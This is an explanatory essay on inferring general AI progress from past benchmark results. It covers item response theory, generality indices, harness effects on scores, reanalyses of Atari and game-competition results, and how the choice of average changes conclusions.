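# Judging the progress of general-purpose AI from past benchmark results

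## What a table of past benchmark results contains, and what is asked of it

A benchmark is a set of problems and a scoring rule that researchers have adopted for comparing AI systems. The problems may be exam questions, video games or photographs to label. A team with a new system usually runs it on a few benchmarks and publishes the scores. Over the years, these scores have formed a record of how well different systems did on different benchmarks. The averages in that record mostly go up, but it is harder to tell whether this is because AI systems have become more capable in general.

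Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, wrote that progress may come from more general systems or from "the exploitation of specific subfamilies of problems", and they considered it crucial for researchers to find out which. A subfamily is a group of problems sharing a feature that a system can exploit without being good at other problems. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, gave a reason to suspect such exploitation. Once a benchmark becomes a target, researchers have an incentive to fit their systems to it, even if this makes the systems less general. They also called how to measure generality an open question.

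Most attempts to judge the progress of general-purpose AI use hindsight analysis, which examines results that other people produced earlier for other purposes.

### Rows, columns and averages

A results table has one row per AI system and one column per problem or benchmark. Each cell holds a score, such as 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer, a percentage, or a number of points in a game. If R(j,i) is the score of system j on problem i, and there are n problems, the system's plain average is the sum of its scores R(j,i) divided by n. This gives every column the same weight, which is itself a judgement about what matters. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, where a task on understanding sports counts for as much in the overall score as a task on causal reasoning.

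Tables of benchmark results differ in how much detail they record. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, use a table of 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions, with each answer marked right or wrong. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a table of 4,395 models but only 19 columns, in which each cell is a model's average over a whole benchmark.

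Every benchmark run first produces fine-grained results. Evaluators routinely discard them once they have the average, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out, and Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. Without the detailed results, serious problems can go unnoticed. One system for classifying faces as male or female had an overall accuracy of 90%, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

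### Three ways for an average to rise

The invented table below lists four systems' scores, from 0 to 100, on six games. Three games are mazes and three are shooting games, and each set runs from easy to hard.

| System | Maze, easy | Maze, medium | Maze, hard | Shooter, easy | Shooter, medium | Shooter, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 75 | 55 | 35 | 75 | 55 | 35 | 55 |
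| C | 60 | 40 | 20 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 55 |
| D | 75 | 55 | 35 | 75 | 55 | 35 | 55 |

Suppose A is last year's system and the other three are this year's. B, C and D each score 15 points higher than A on average. B improved on every game. C gained 30 points on each shooting game and nothing on the mazes, so all its progress is within one subfamily. D's developers took A unchanged, added software that keeps notes between moves, and entered it under a new name.

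A reader can tell system C from system B by looking at the columns. The rows for B and D contain exactly the same numbers, so no calculation on the table can distinguish those two. That requires knowing how the testers ran each system, which the table doesn't record.

Real tables include models with similar overall scores but different strengths. In the data that Luo and colleagues analysed, two models built on Llama 3, OpenBuddy and Smaug, got 64.97% and 64.85% of the questions right, a difference of seven answers out of 5,761. But OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug did better on a type of logical deduction.

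Subfamilies can divide questions in ways nobody would expect, though. Luo and colleagues also compare two variants of the model Mistral 7B on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. Their totals differ by four, but one variant is about 30 percentage points ahead on the questions whose correct option is A, and the other is about 35 points ahead where the correct option is C. The position of the correct option has nothing to do with humour. The questions with answer A may happen to differ in content from the others, but in a further experiment on 18 models and four benchmarks, questions grouped by correct answer more strongly when the evaluators scored the option's letter than when they scored its text, which suggests that the format contributes a lot to such patterns.

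Changing how a test is run can shift a score as much as a new model can. The software, prompts and tools that testers use to run a system on a benchmark are called a harness. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Eval Ever* that the model LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, because it was run with different harnesses.

A more recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at best on the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% on a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Two months earlier, the model's developer, OpenAI, had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*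 (2026) that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games with the same two features switched on. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but Astra also scored higher with these features in ARC Prize's own runs.

Some news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol. That comparison mixes two harnesses, as TNW, which had also published it, explains in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still more than half of the reported rise. Whether the remainder counts as progress depends on whether the question is about the model alone or the model together with the software its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

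### Hard problems and one kind of problem

Whether a system is specialised depends on which problems it fails at, since every system fails at some. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo explain this with a pocket calculator. An ordinary one fails on numbers too long for its display, but people still consider it general for multiplication. No one would consider a calculator general if it could multiply only even numbers, however long the numbers it accepted.

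Two calculators can easily get the same average score while having different limits. Suppose a test draws pairs of whole numbers at random between 1 and 1,000,000. One calculator accepts only numbers up to 500,000, and the other accepts only even numbers. Each can handle both numbers in a quarter of the pairs, so both average 25%. If the questions are sorted by the larger number in each pair, the size-limited calculator gets everything right up to 500,000 and everything wrong after that, while the even-only calculator gets about a quarter right in every size range. The even-only calculator's failures are unrelated to difficulty, which indicates that it handles only a subfamily of the questions.

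However, this distinction requires a reason to call large numbers "hard" but odd numbers only "different". In multiplication, large numbers are harder because more digits mean more steps. For video games or exam questions, there is often no such reason, so analysts judge difficulty by how many systems succeed at each problem. If nearly all the calculators in a results table accepted only even numbers, odd numbers would have a low success rate. The analysis would then rank odd numbers as hard and the even-only calculators as perfectly general. Estimates of this sort are population-dependent, meaning that they change when someone adds other systems or problems to the table. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge this about their own estimates.

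### The item response curve

To sort failures by difficulty, one needs a number for difficulty. The usual source is item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests. An item response model treats each AI system as an examinee and each problem as a test item, and gives the chance that the one succeeds on the other. In the common two-parameter version the formula is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

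P is the system's chance of solving the problem, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The system's ability is θ (theta), the problem's difficulty is b, and the problem's discrimination is a, which is how sharply success on the problem separates more able systems from less able ones. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so one can be subtracted from the other. When they are equal, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so a problem's difficulty is the ability at which a system has an even chance of solving it.

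Suppose a system with ability θ = 1 attempts two problems that both have discrimination a = 1.5. The easy problem has difficulty b = −1, so a(θ − b) is 1.5 × 2 = 3, e^(−3) is about 0.05, and P is 1/1.05, or 95%. The hard problem has difficulty b = 2, so a(θ − b) is −1.5, e^(1.5) is about 4.48, and P is 1/5.48, or 18%.

If the discrimination were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the same two chances would be 73% and 38%, and success on the problem would be much weaker evidence of ability. Differences this large are common. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits the curve to language models on eight benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer, and finds that discrimination varies about tenfold within each benchmark. Discrimination can even be negative, which means that more able systems do worse on the problem than less able ones.

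The formula does not account for lucky guesses. This matters little for video games, where random play scores poorly. But a system that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right, so a three-parameter version of the curve adds a minimum success rate.

Software estimates a, b and θ from the results table, since none of them can be observed directly. It typically starts with rough guesses for the abilities, works out which difficulties and discriminations would fit them, re-estimates the abilities from those, and repeats. The estimates for problems can be unreliable, because a table may hold only tens or hundreds of distinct AI systems, whereas a school test has a far larger sample of pupils. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and also cautions that "ability" means performance within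 a given benchmark domain and test procedure, not intelligence.

A more serious limitation is that the two-parameter curve cannot represent specialists when all discriminations are positive. Luo and colleagues note that it then puts the systems in the same order on every problem, because the system with the higher θ always has the better chance of success. In the invented table, however, B beats C on every maze and C beats B on every shooter, which no pair of abilities can reproduce. Such specialization shows up only as a poor fit between the curve and the scores, so an analyst who looks only at the estimated abilities has assumed that the systems rank the same way in every subfamily, which is the point in dispute.

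A table of past benchmark results needs something added to it. Luo and colleagues place systems and problems on a map and give each system a lower chance of success on problems far from it. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo add an index of generality, based on how much a system's scores vary among problems of equal difficulty.

### What old results are good for

Hindsight analysis is attractive partly because it saves money. Batzner and colleagues have gathered results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks into one repository, and they conservatively estimate that repeating those runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on Astra's best run with the standard harness alone. Past results also include scores for systems that nobody runs any more, and these scores are needed to answer questions about progress over many years.

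On the other hand, nobody chose the systems, the problems or the conditions with this question in mind.

The repository's coverage is patchy. It held a little over 200,000 aggregate results in May 2026. A table of all its models against all its benchmarks would have about 50 million cells, so even if no two results share a cell, about 99.6% of the table is empty. The results are also heavily concentrated on a few well-known products. Five companies account for 23 of the 24 systems that evaluators tested most often. These figures don't account for scores that developers chose not to publish.

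The repository also mostly lacks information about the conditions under which the models were tested. In 98% of its rows, there is no usable entry for the platform on which the model ran. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank, and each had been scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia did answer, and its score was low but above zero. Anyone reanalysing the official scores would have mistaken a technical fault for a lack of ability.

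Even a complete and accurate table would not show what caused the scores in it. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), a reanalysis of 51 models on 12 benchmarks, acknowledges that its evidence is purely observational. The study did not alter any model's training, so it can show that scores are correlated but not why. A table also cannot explain why scores change over time. Later models score higher on MMLU-Pro than earlier ones did on MMLU, although MMLU-Pro is harder by design. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* notes that the averages are consistent with a real gain in capability, but also with contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a system's training data.

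In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no benchmark can stand for general ability, because benchmarks are "inherently specific, finite and contextual". Adding more tasks would not solve this. The paper's title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The paper also shows how haphazardly benchmark tasks were chosen. The creators of GLUE, a well-known test of "general language understanding", collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing.

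This is a strong objection to calling any score a measure of general ability. It matters less for the 2018 question, because Raji and colleagues accept that a collection of tasks can show whether a system generalises across the tasks in it. If a system's gains are concentrated in one subfamily of the table, that is good reason to doubt its generality, whatever lies outside the table. Evenly spread gains support generality only across the problems in the table, and extending the finding to other problems requires a further argument.

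## Difficulty, ability and generality estimated from game-playing results

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo looked for specialisation in two tables of video-game results. They chose games partly because the tables were large for the time. Many researchers had already run their systems on the same two collections of games, each of which mixes very different kinds.

### The two tables

The first collection is the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of games for the Atari 2600, a console of the late 1970s and 1980s. The analysis uses only papers from a literature search that gave scores for all of the 49 most commonly used games, which left about 40 techniques from about a dozen papers. Most of the techniques use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which moves bring points, and many are variants of a network called DQN. Researchers retrain such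 a network for different games, so a "general" technique here is a training method that works on many games, not one trained player that can handle them all.

The analysis leaves out every technique that looks ahead by running a copy of the game. Human players can rely only on the screen, and the analysis assumes that results obtained under different rules should not be combined.

The second table comes from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition. Entrants wrote 23 controllers, which are programs that choose the moves. Each controller played five levels of each of 49 games, five times per level, for a total of 28,175 trials. The organisers kept the games secret beforehand so that nobody could tailor a controller to them. Unlike the Atari techniques, the controllers could try out moves in a simulator before making them. The analysis treats each level of each game as a separate problem,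 so it began with 245 problems.

Atari games award points on different scales, so 10,000 may be a poor score in one game and 50 a good score in another. Scores are therefore usually rescaled so that random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100 in each game. For this analysis, a rescaled score of 100 or more counted as a pass. In the competition, a controller passed a level if it won at least as often as it lost, which with five attempts means at least three wins. Difficulty and ability were estimated from passes and failures, while the measures of variation described below were calculated from graded scores between 0 and 1.

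On seven Atari games no technique reached the human score, and on one, *Krull*, every technique did. An item response model cannot estimate a game's parameters when every technique has the same result, so these eight games were excluded, leaving 41. In the competition, 154 of the 245 levels remained.

### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Birnbaum's method produced the estimates by alternating between the systems' abilities and the games' difficulties and discriminations. At each step, it chose the values that made the observed passes and failures most probable.

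For example, suppose five systems have provisional abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and only the last two pass a certain game. If b = 0.5 and a = 2, the item response curve gives them chances of passing of about 1%, 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. Multiplying the chances that the first three fail and the last two pass gives the probability of the actual outcome, about 0.48. With b = −0.5 and the same a, that probability would be 0.18, so b = 0.5 fits the results better.

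However, when every stronger system passed and every weaker one failed, the estimated discrimination can grow without limit. Raising the discrimination, a, from 2 to 10 increases the probability of the outcome from 0.48 to 0.99, and a still steeper curve increases it further. This pattern arises easily when there are few systems, and it probably explains why the estimated discrimination is 58 for the Atari game *Asterix* and 123 for one level of a competition game called *Wait for breakfast*. Such large values show little more than that the stronger systems passed and the weaker ones failed.

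Some of the difficulties are equally hard to take literally. Two competition levels have an estimated difficulty of 84.53 and a discrimination of 0.04. The abilities lie roughly between −3 and 3, and over that range the chance of passing these levels rises only from 2.9% to 3.7%. The difficulty of 84.53 is the ability at which this almost flat curve would reach 50%, far above the estimated ability of any controller.

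For the competition, the software estimated 308 values for the levels (two for each) from the records of only 23 controllers. The paper reports a check of how well each curve fitted the data, and recommends repeating the estimation from different starting values. No model was discarded for bad fit or inconsistency. This is somewhat reassuring, but a test of fit can't detect much with 23 observations per level.

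### When stronger systems do worse

Four of the 41 Atari games and six of the 154 competition levels had negative discrimination, meaning that more able systems passed them less often. *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), the journal version of the study, lists all ten. The four Atari games are *Venture* (−0.64), *Centipede* (−0.41), *Video Pinball* (−0.29) and *Tennis* (−0.13).

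*Tennis* shows how this can happen. A player has to do something fairly complicated before earning any reward, but can avoid heavy losses by never serving. A technique that has learned only not to serve can therefore outscore one that has learned to play but loses rallies. The paper suggests this as a possible explanation but does not check it by watching the techniques play.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo also call *Tennis* the most difficult of the Atari games because its estimated difficulty (b = 8.22) is the highest, but this misreads the number. When discrimination (a) is negative, the curve falls as ability (θ) rises, and every system whose ability is below b has a better than even chance of passing. With a = −0.13, a weak technique (θ = −2) passes *Tennis* 79% of the time and a strong one (θ = 2) 69% of the time. In a more extreme case, they list the competition level factorymanager.3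 as the third most difficult, with b = 20.9 and a = −0.15, but with these values a controller of average ability would pass it 96% of the time.

An analyst can't sort problems by difficulty while any of them have negative discrimination. The paper removes these problems before drawing its curves of success against difficulty, so the mislabelling doesn't affect those curves. Removing them also has a drawback, discussed below.

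### Regularity and generality

The simplest way to check whether a system is a specialist is to measure how much its scores vary. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo define regularity as 1 divided by the variance of a system's scores across all problems. A system that excels at some games and fails at others has low regularity.

As they point out, regularity doesn't account for why scores vary. Any system that passes easy games and fails hard ones has scattered scores too. If every score is 0 or 1, regularity adds no information beyond the average, because the variance is always p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of problems solved.

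Their generality index deals with this by measuring variation only among problems of equal difficulty:

γ = 1 / (sum over difficulty levels of the variance within each level)

The table below applies both measures to four invented players. Each player attempts eight problems, two at each of four difficulty levels, and each cell shows a player's scores on the two problems at that level.

| Player | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (hardest) | Average | Regularity | γ |
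|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 4 | infinite |
| B | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | infinite | infinite |
| D | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 4 | infinite |

Player A solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it. Player B solves half the problems at every level, like the calculator that could multiply only even numbers. They have the same average and the same regularity, but the index γ was designed to distinguish them. A's scores never vary within a level, so the variances sum to 0 and γ is infinite, while B has a variance of 0.25 at each of the four levels, so the variances sum to 1 and γ is 1.

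The index goes wrong for C and D. C scores 0.5 on everything, however easy, and the index rates it as perfectly general. D solves only the hardest problems and gets the same rating, because the formula doesn't account for which levels are easy and which are hard. Even a player that scored 0 on everything would have infinite generality. The paper correctly states that γ is at its maximum when a system is perfect up to some difficulty and fails beyond it, but other patterns reach the same maximum, including some that are the opposite of what people usually mean by general.

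The fitted item response model does not help measure γ. If the problems discriminate about equally, it gives every system a curve of the same shape, shifted further to the right for more able systems, so γ comes out nearly the same for all. The actual scores were therefore used instead. The games were sorted by estimated difficulty into a few bins, and each system's average and variance were examined within each bin.

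### What the authors found

More able systems were less regular, with a correlation between ability and regularity of −0.68 for the Atari techniques and −0.84 for the competition controllers. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a system that fails at nearly everything has very consistent scores.

Ability and generality, however, were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.16 for Atari and −0.03 for the competition. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo drew the "reassuring" conclusion that progress on the two benchmarks was "not significantly due to a loss of generality".

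They also thought the individual ratings made sense given how the systems work. The controller AIJim had high generality. It uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and favours moves that turned out well, and that approach does well in several related domains. NovTea had medium to low generality. It is a planning method with a pruning rule tuned specifically to do better than tree search in this competition. These explanations are sensible, but they were proposed after the ratings were known and cover only two of the 23 controllers.

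The plot accompanying these correlations measures generality by the slope of each system's curve where its average score is 0.5, rather than by γ, on the grounds that a general system's success should fall off steeply. The reported correlations with generality apparently use this proxy too. It can disagree with γ. Player C's curve is flat, which gives it the lowest possible generality by slope but perfect generality by γ. The slope is the more sensible measure in this case.

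The correlations are also imprecise. With about 40 techniques, the 95% interval around −0.16 is roughly −0.45 to 0.16. With 23 controllers, the interval around −0.03 is roughly −0.44 to 0.39. Both calculations assume that the techniques or controllers are independent, but many of the Atari techniques are related to DQN, so the true uncertainty is larger. These results are compatible with a moderate loss of generality among the more able systems.

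Another problem with the word "progress" is that the analysis compares less able systems with more able ones, not earlier with later ones. For Atari this is perhaps a fair substitute, because newer techniques have mostly scored higher. The 23 controllers, however, all entered a single year's competition, so their results can show whether the better entrants were more specialised but cannot show change over time.

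A correlation near zero does not mean that the systems were general either, because it would also occur if weak and strong systems were equally specialised. The paper cites earlier work on the competition that had raised doubts about the controllers' generality, having found that different controllers were best at different games and none dominated the rest.

### The games that nobody passed

The seven Atari games on which every technique fell short of the human score were *Alien*, *Asteroids*, *Bowling*, *Gravitar*, *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Private Eye*. Excluding them was technically sound because a game's estimated difficulty becomes infinite if no system passes it. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) likewise points out that no estimate of this kind can establish how difficult a problem is before it is solved.

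Still, the study was meant to test whether systems were neglecting some subfamily of problems, and a weakness common to all of them would show up in exactly these columns. A human player reaches the human score on all seven by definition, and later techniques did too. So seven of the 49 games had no influence on a conclusion about generality across the collection.

Including them would not have solved the problem. Suppose ten systems that cannot plan play four games that test quick reactions and four that require planning a few moves ahead. Nine of the systems pass each reaction game, and one passes each planning game by luck. As with odd numbers among the even-only calculators, the pass rates make the planning games look hard, even if any child could solve them. A system that passes all four reaction games and no planning games will look just like player A, and its γ will be infinite.

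Now suppose ten more systems join the table, and they can plan but react slowly. Nine of them pass each planning game, and one passes each reaction game. Each of the eight games now has ten passes from twenty systems, so all eight are equally difficult. The original system's scores haven't changed, but it passes half the games at this one difficulty level and fails the other half. Its variance there is 0.25, and its γ has dropped from infinity to 4.

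An index based on population-dependent difficulty can therefore detect that a system is more specialised than its peers, but not a specialisation that it shares with them. The Atari techniques were very similar. Nearly all of them learned by reinforcement from the screen, and techniques that plan by looking ahead were deliberately removed. There were good reasons for removing them, but doing so made the table of results resemble the first ten systems in the example.

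Someone can also produce this effect on purpose. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021) describes how adding enough copies of a system that is good only at a narrow set of hard problems makes the other systems the outliers. AI systems are easy to copy, and the published record already contains many near-duplicates. The 2018 study dropped results that correlated with others at more than 0.99 but kept versions of the same technique with different settings.

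### Bins, discarded problems and the authors' replies

The value of γ also depends on how the problems are grouped. With too many bins, each contains only a few games and the variances become unstable. With too few, games of quite different difficulty are grouped together, and with only one bin, γ is the same as regularity. Merging levels 2 and 3 in the table above would lower player A's γ from infinity to 4 and raise player B's from 1 to 1.33. Merging level 1 with 2 and level 3 with 4 instead would leave A's at infinity. A perfectly general system therefore has an infinite γ only if the limit of its ability falls at the edge of a bin.

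Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo required at least four bins with at least ten problems in each, or at least 40 problems in total. Atari had 41 usable games, but only 37 remained after they removed the four with negative discrimination. Either one bin had fewer than ten games, or they formed the bins before removing those four.

Removing those problems makes the curves more orderly, but it also removes evidence. A game that strong systems fail and weak ones pass may be a bad test, perhaps because its outcome depends on chance or its scoring rewards odd behaviour, as in *Tennis*. Or it may belong to a subfamily of games that the strong systems handle poorly. The paper discusses both possibilities and warns that eliminating problems with low discrimination can become a way to make every system look more general. If a problem is simply unlike the others, the paper suggests adding more of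 its kind. That is good advice for someone designing a benchmark, but someone reanalysing a finished table of results can't add problems.

There were also very few systems, only 40 techniques and 23 controllers. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later gave a rule of thumb that estimating difficulty with an item response model takes well over 200 respondents, far more than were available here.

The paper's guidelines also advise against adding many small variations of the same problem, because such clusters let systems specialise and distort generality most of all. But its analysis of the competition data treats up to five levels of the same game as separate problems.

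Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo proposed several ways to manage population-dependence. An analyst can estimate the difficulties once, publish them and reuse them for new systems, updating them only when the population has changed a lot. This keeps an old system's rating from shifting whenever a new one appears. It doesn't correct for a shared weakness, since planning games in the example above would still have high difficulty estimates.

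They also suggest including systems whose strength the analyst can control. One earlier study used a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, and set its strength by the number of trees. This anchors the ability scale, but adding trees makes a stronger classifier of the same type, so a weakness common to that type would remain. Finally, they suggest deriving difficulty from the tasks themselves. Where this can be done, it is the only one of the three suggestions that directly addresses the problem of shared weaknesses, because the scale does not use any system's failures.

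### The index revised

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues replaced the 2018 index in 2021. The new version starts from the curve ψ(h), which is a system's average score on problems of difficulty h. Its capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A second quantity gives more weight to success at higher difficulties:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

From these they calculate the spread, S, and define generality as its inverse, Γ:

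S = √(2M − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/S

If a system succeeds at everything up to difficulty Ψ and fails at everything beyond it, M is exactly Ψ²/2, so the spread is 0 and generality is infinite. For a given capability, moving any success from easier to harder problems increases M and lowers generality. The paper also gives a normalised version that runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for a system whose success is unrelated to difficulty.

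Suppose the four levels in the earlier table each cover one unit of difficulty. All four players then have a capability of 2. Player A has a spread of 0 and a normalised generality of +1. Player D, which solves only the hardest problems, has an M of 6, a spread of √8 and a normalised generality of −1. Player C, which scores 0.5 on everything, has a spread of 2 and a normalised generality of 0. So the revised measure corrects both errors in the 2018 index.

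But the new measure introduces another problem by giving players B and C exactly the same rating. It uses only the average at each level, and both players average 0.5 at every level. B solves half the problems completely, while C half-solves all of them, a difference that matters to anyone looking for neglected subfamilies. The 2018 index separated the two players, though it rated C too high.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also state that generality "cannot be calculated from curve slopes", because real curves are often too jagged to have a meaningful slope. This undercuts the proxy in the 2018 plot. They reanalysed both collections of games with the new measure, this time using 23 AI systems and a human reference on 45 Atari games. For Atari, the correlation between capability and normalised generality was −0.01 when they judged a game's difficulty by how many systems did worse than the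 human, and −0.17 when they derived difficulty from how the systems ranked on each game. For the competition, the correlation was 0.02.

These figures are very close to those from 2018, so the choice of slope doesn't seem to be why there is almost no correlation. The choice of population could still be the reason, since both analyses estimated difficulty from the results of the systems under study.

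Average generality was high, at 0.88 and 0.83 for the two Atari analyses and 0.78 for the competition. The paper treats such averages as a sign of how much of the population's behaviour difficulty explains. For these games, though, the high averages result partly from how difficulty is defined. If a game counts as difficult because many systems fail it, the average success rate must fall as difficulty rises, and systems will tend to look general. In the paper's tests where difficulty was derived from the tasks themselves, averages ranged more widely, from 0.28 for rats remembering odours to 0.84 for programs classifying irises.

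The generality measure seems able to identify specialists when the difficulty scale doesn't depend on their results. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions had high capability but less generality than most of the humans on letter-series puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, where difficulty was computed from the puzzles themselves. The programs solved some hard series that fitted such progressions but failed simple ones that didn't.

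Spearman's law of diminishing returns is a hypothesis in psychology that performance on different mental tests depends less on a common factor among more able people. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) notes a "striking similarity" between this hypothesis and the question of whether the best-performing AI methods are also the most general. The 2021 study found no sign of a negative relationship between ability and generality in most of its 13 analyses of humans, animals and machines. The clearest exception was one of the two analyses of iris classifiers, with a correlation of −0.32.

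### Curves of success for language models

Researchers have since applied these ideas to language models. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should stop trying to measure the intelligence of language models and measure their generality instead. Its main argument is that a system that fails only trivial tasks can have the same average score as one that fails only the hardest, so a good evaluation has to show how performance varies with task difficulty.

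They credit their formula to the 2021 study, but that study's formula is different. Theirs measures how far a system's successes are scattered around their average difficulty. A system that is perfect up to difficulty 2 and fails above it has a squared spread of 2³/12, about 0.67, where the 2021 formula gives 0. If the system improves until it is perfect up to difficulty 4, its squared spread rises to 4³/12, about 5.33, and its generality drops by almost two-thirds. A measure that falls when a system solves everything it did before and more isn't suitable for judging progress. But the argument for looking at the curve's shape doesn't depend on this formula.

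Hernández-Orallo's 2026 paper plots success rate against difficulty for twelve language models, with difficulty computed from the problems themselves. It summarises each curve by the model's ability, defined as the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time.

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether newer language models have only become more able or whether their curves have also changed shape. On a set of software tasks, recent gains seemed to have shifted towards the harder ones. A statistical model in which newer systems differ only in having higher overall ability mostly reproduces this pattern, because once systems pass nearly all the easy tasks, improvements can only show up on harder ones.

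To look for any change that remained, they used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Their data covered 66 language models and 1,055 problems, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard without reference to the models' results. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone and used it to predict success on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview came out, did better on hard problems than predicted. Under their most conservative assumption, the difference is equivalent to solving about 25% of hard problems instead of about 18%. They limit the claim to competitive programming.

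Meng and colleagues first considered letting the software estimate discrimination freely, as the 2018 study did. When they tried to estimate it together with the effect of the release period, the results were unstable, and even the sign of the effect depended on the starting values. Higher discrimination for hard problems and an extra advantage for newer models on those problems could each explain the same scores. They therefore fixed the discrimination of hard problems at several plausible values and reported the result for each.

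A gain confined to hard problems also makes a curve flatter, so it would tend to appear as a loss of generality under both the slope proxy of 2018 and the 2021 measure, even if the newer models have not become worse at anything. An analyst has to look at the separate success rates to tell whether a flatter curve means that a system neglects some easy problems or has begun to solve some hard ones.

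## How the choice of average changes the Atari record

An analyst can also re-examine the Atari scores without an item response model, by averaging them differently. Depending on the average, the same agents (programs that play the games) seem either to have improved at games in general or to have become excellent at some while failing completely at others. The difference matters because *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) offered the collection of games as a way to evaluate "general, domain-independent AI technology".

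### Points as a percentage of human play

The usual rescaling of Atari results, with random play at 0% and a human player at 100%, gives an agent a human-normalised score in each game:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

For the game *Boxing*, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists 0.1 points for random play and 12.1 for the human. An agent with 100 points therefore has a normalised score of 99.9/12, or 833%.

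Other games leave much less room to score above the human. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists *Skiing* scores of −17,098 for random play, −4,337 for the human and −3,272 for a perfect run. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human is 100%, a perfect run scores only 108%, so an average of *Skiing* and *Boxing* would mostly reflect the *Boxing* score.

The human reference score also differs between papers. For *Alien*, *Improving Weak World Models* uses 7,127.7 points and *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) uses 6,371.3. An agent that scores 6,700 points is at 94% of human level by the first reference and 105% by the second.

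Changing the reference scores affects how much each game counts in the combined score, but not which of two agents is better at a particular game.

### Five summaries of the same scores

The mean is the average of the normalised scores, and the median is the middle score when the games are ranked by score. The capped mean is the average after lowering every score above 100% to 100% and raising every negative score to 0%. A low percentile describes an agent's weakest games. Its 5th percentile is the score that it exceeds on about 95% of the games.

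*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, a compromise between the mean and the median. It is the average of the middle half of the scores, pooled from every training run on every game.

Suppose agent A scores 1,000% on four games and 0% on six others, while agent B scores 110% on all ten.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
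|---|---|---|
| Mean | 400% | 110% |
| Median | 0% | 110% |
| Capped mean | 40% | 100% |
| 5th percentile | 0% | 110% |
| Interquartile mean | 300% | 110% |

If each agent has four identical runs per game, A has 24 scores of 0% and 16 of 1,000%. The interquartile mean drops the ten lowest and ten highest scores, leaving 14 zeros and six scores of 1,000%, which average 300%.

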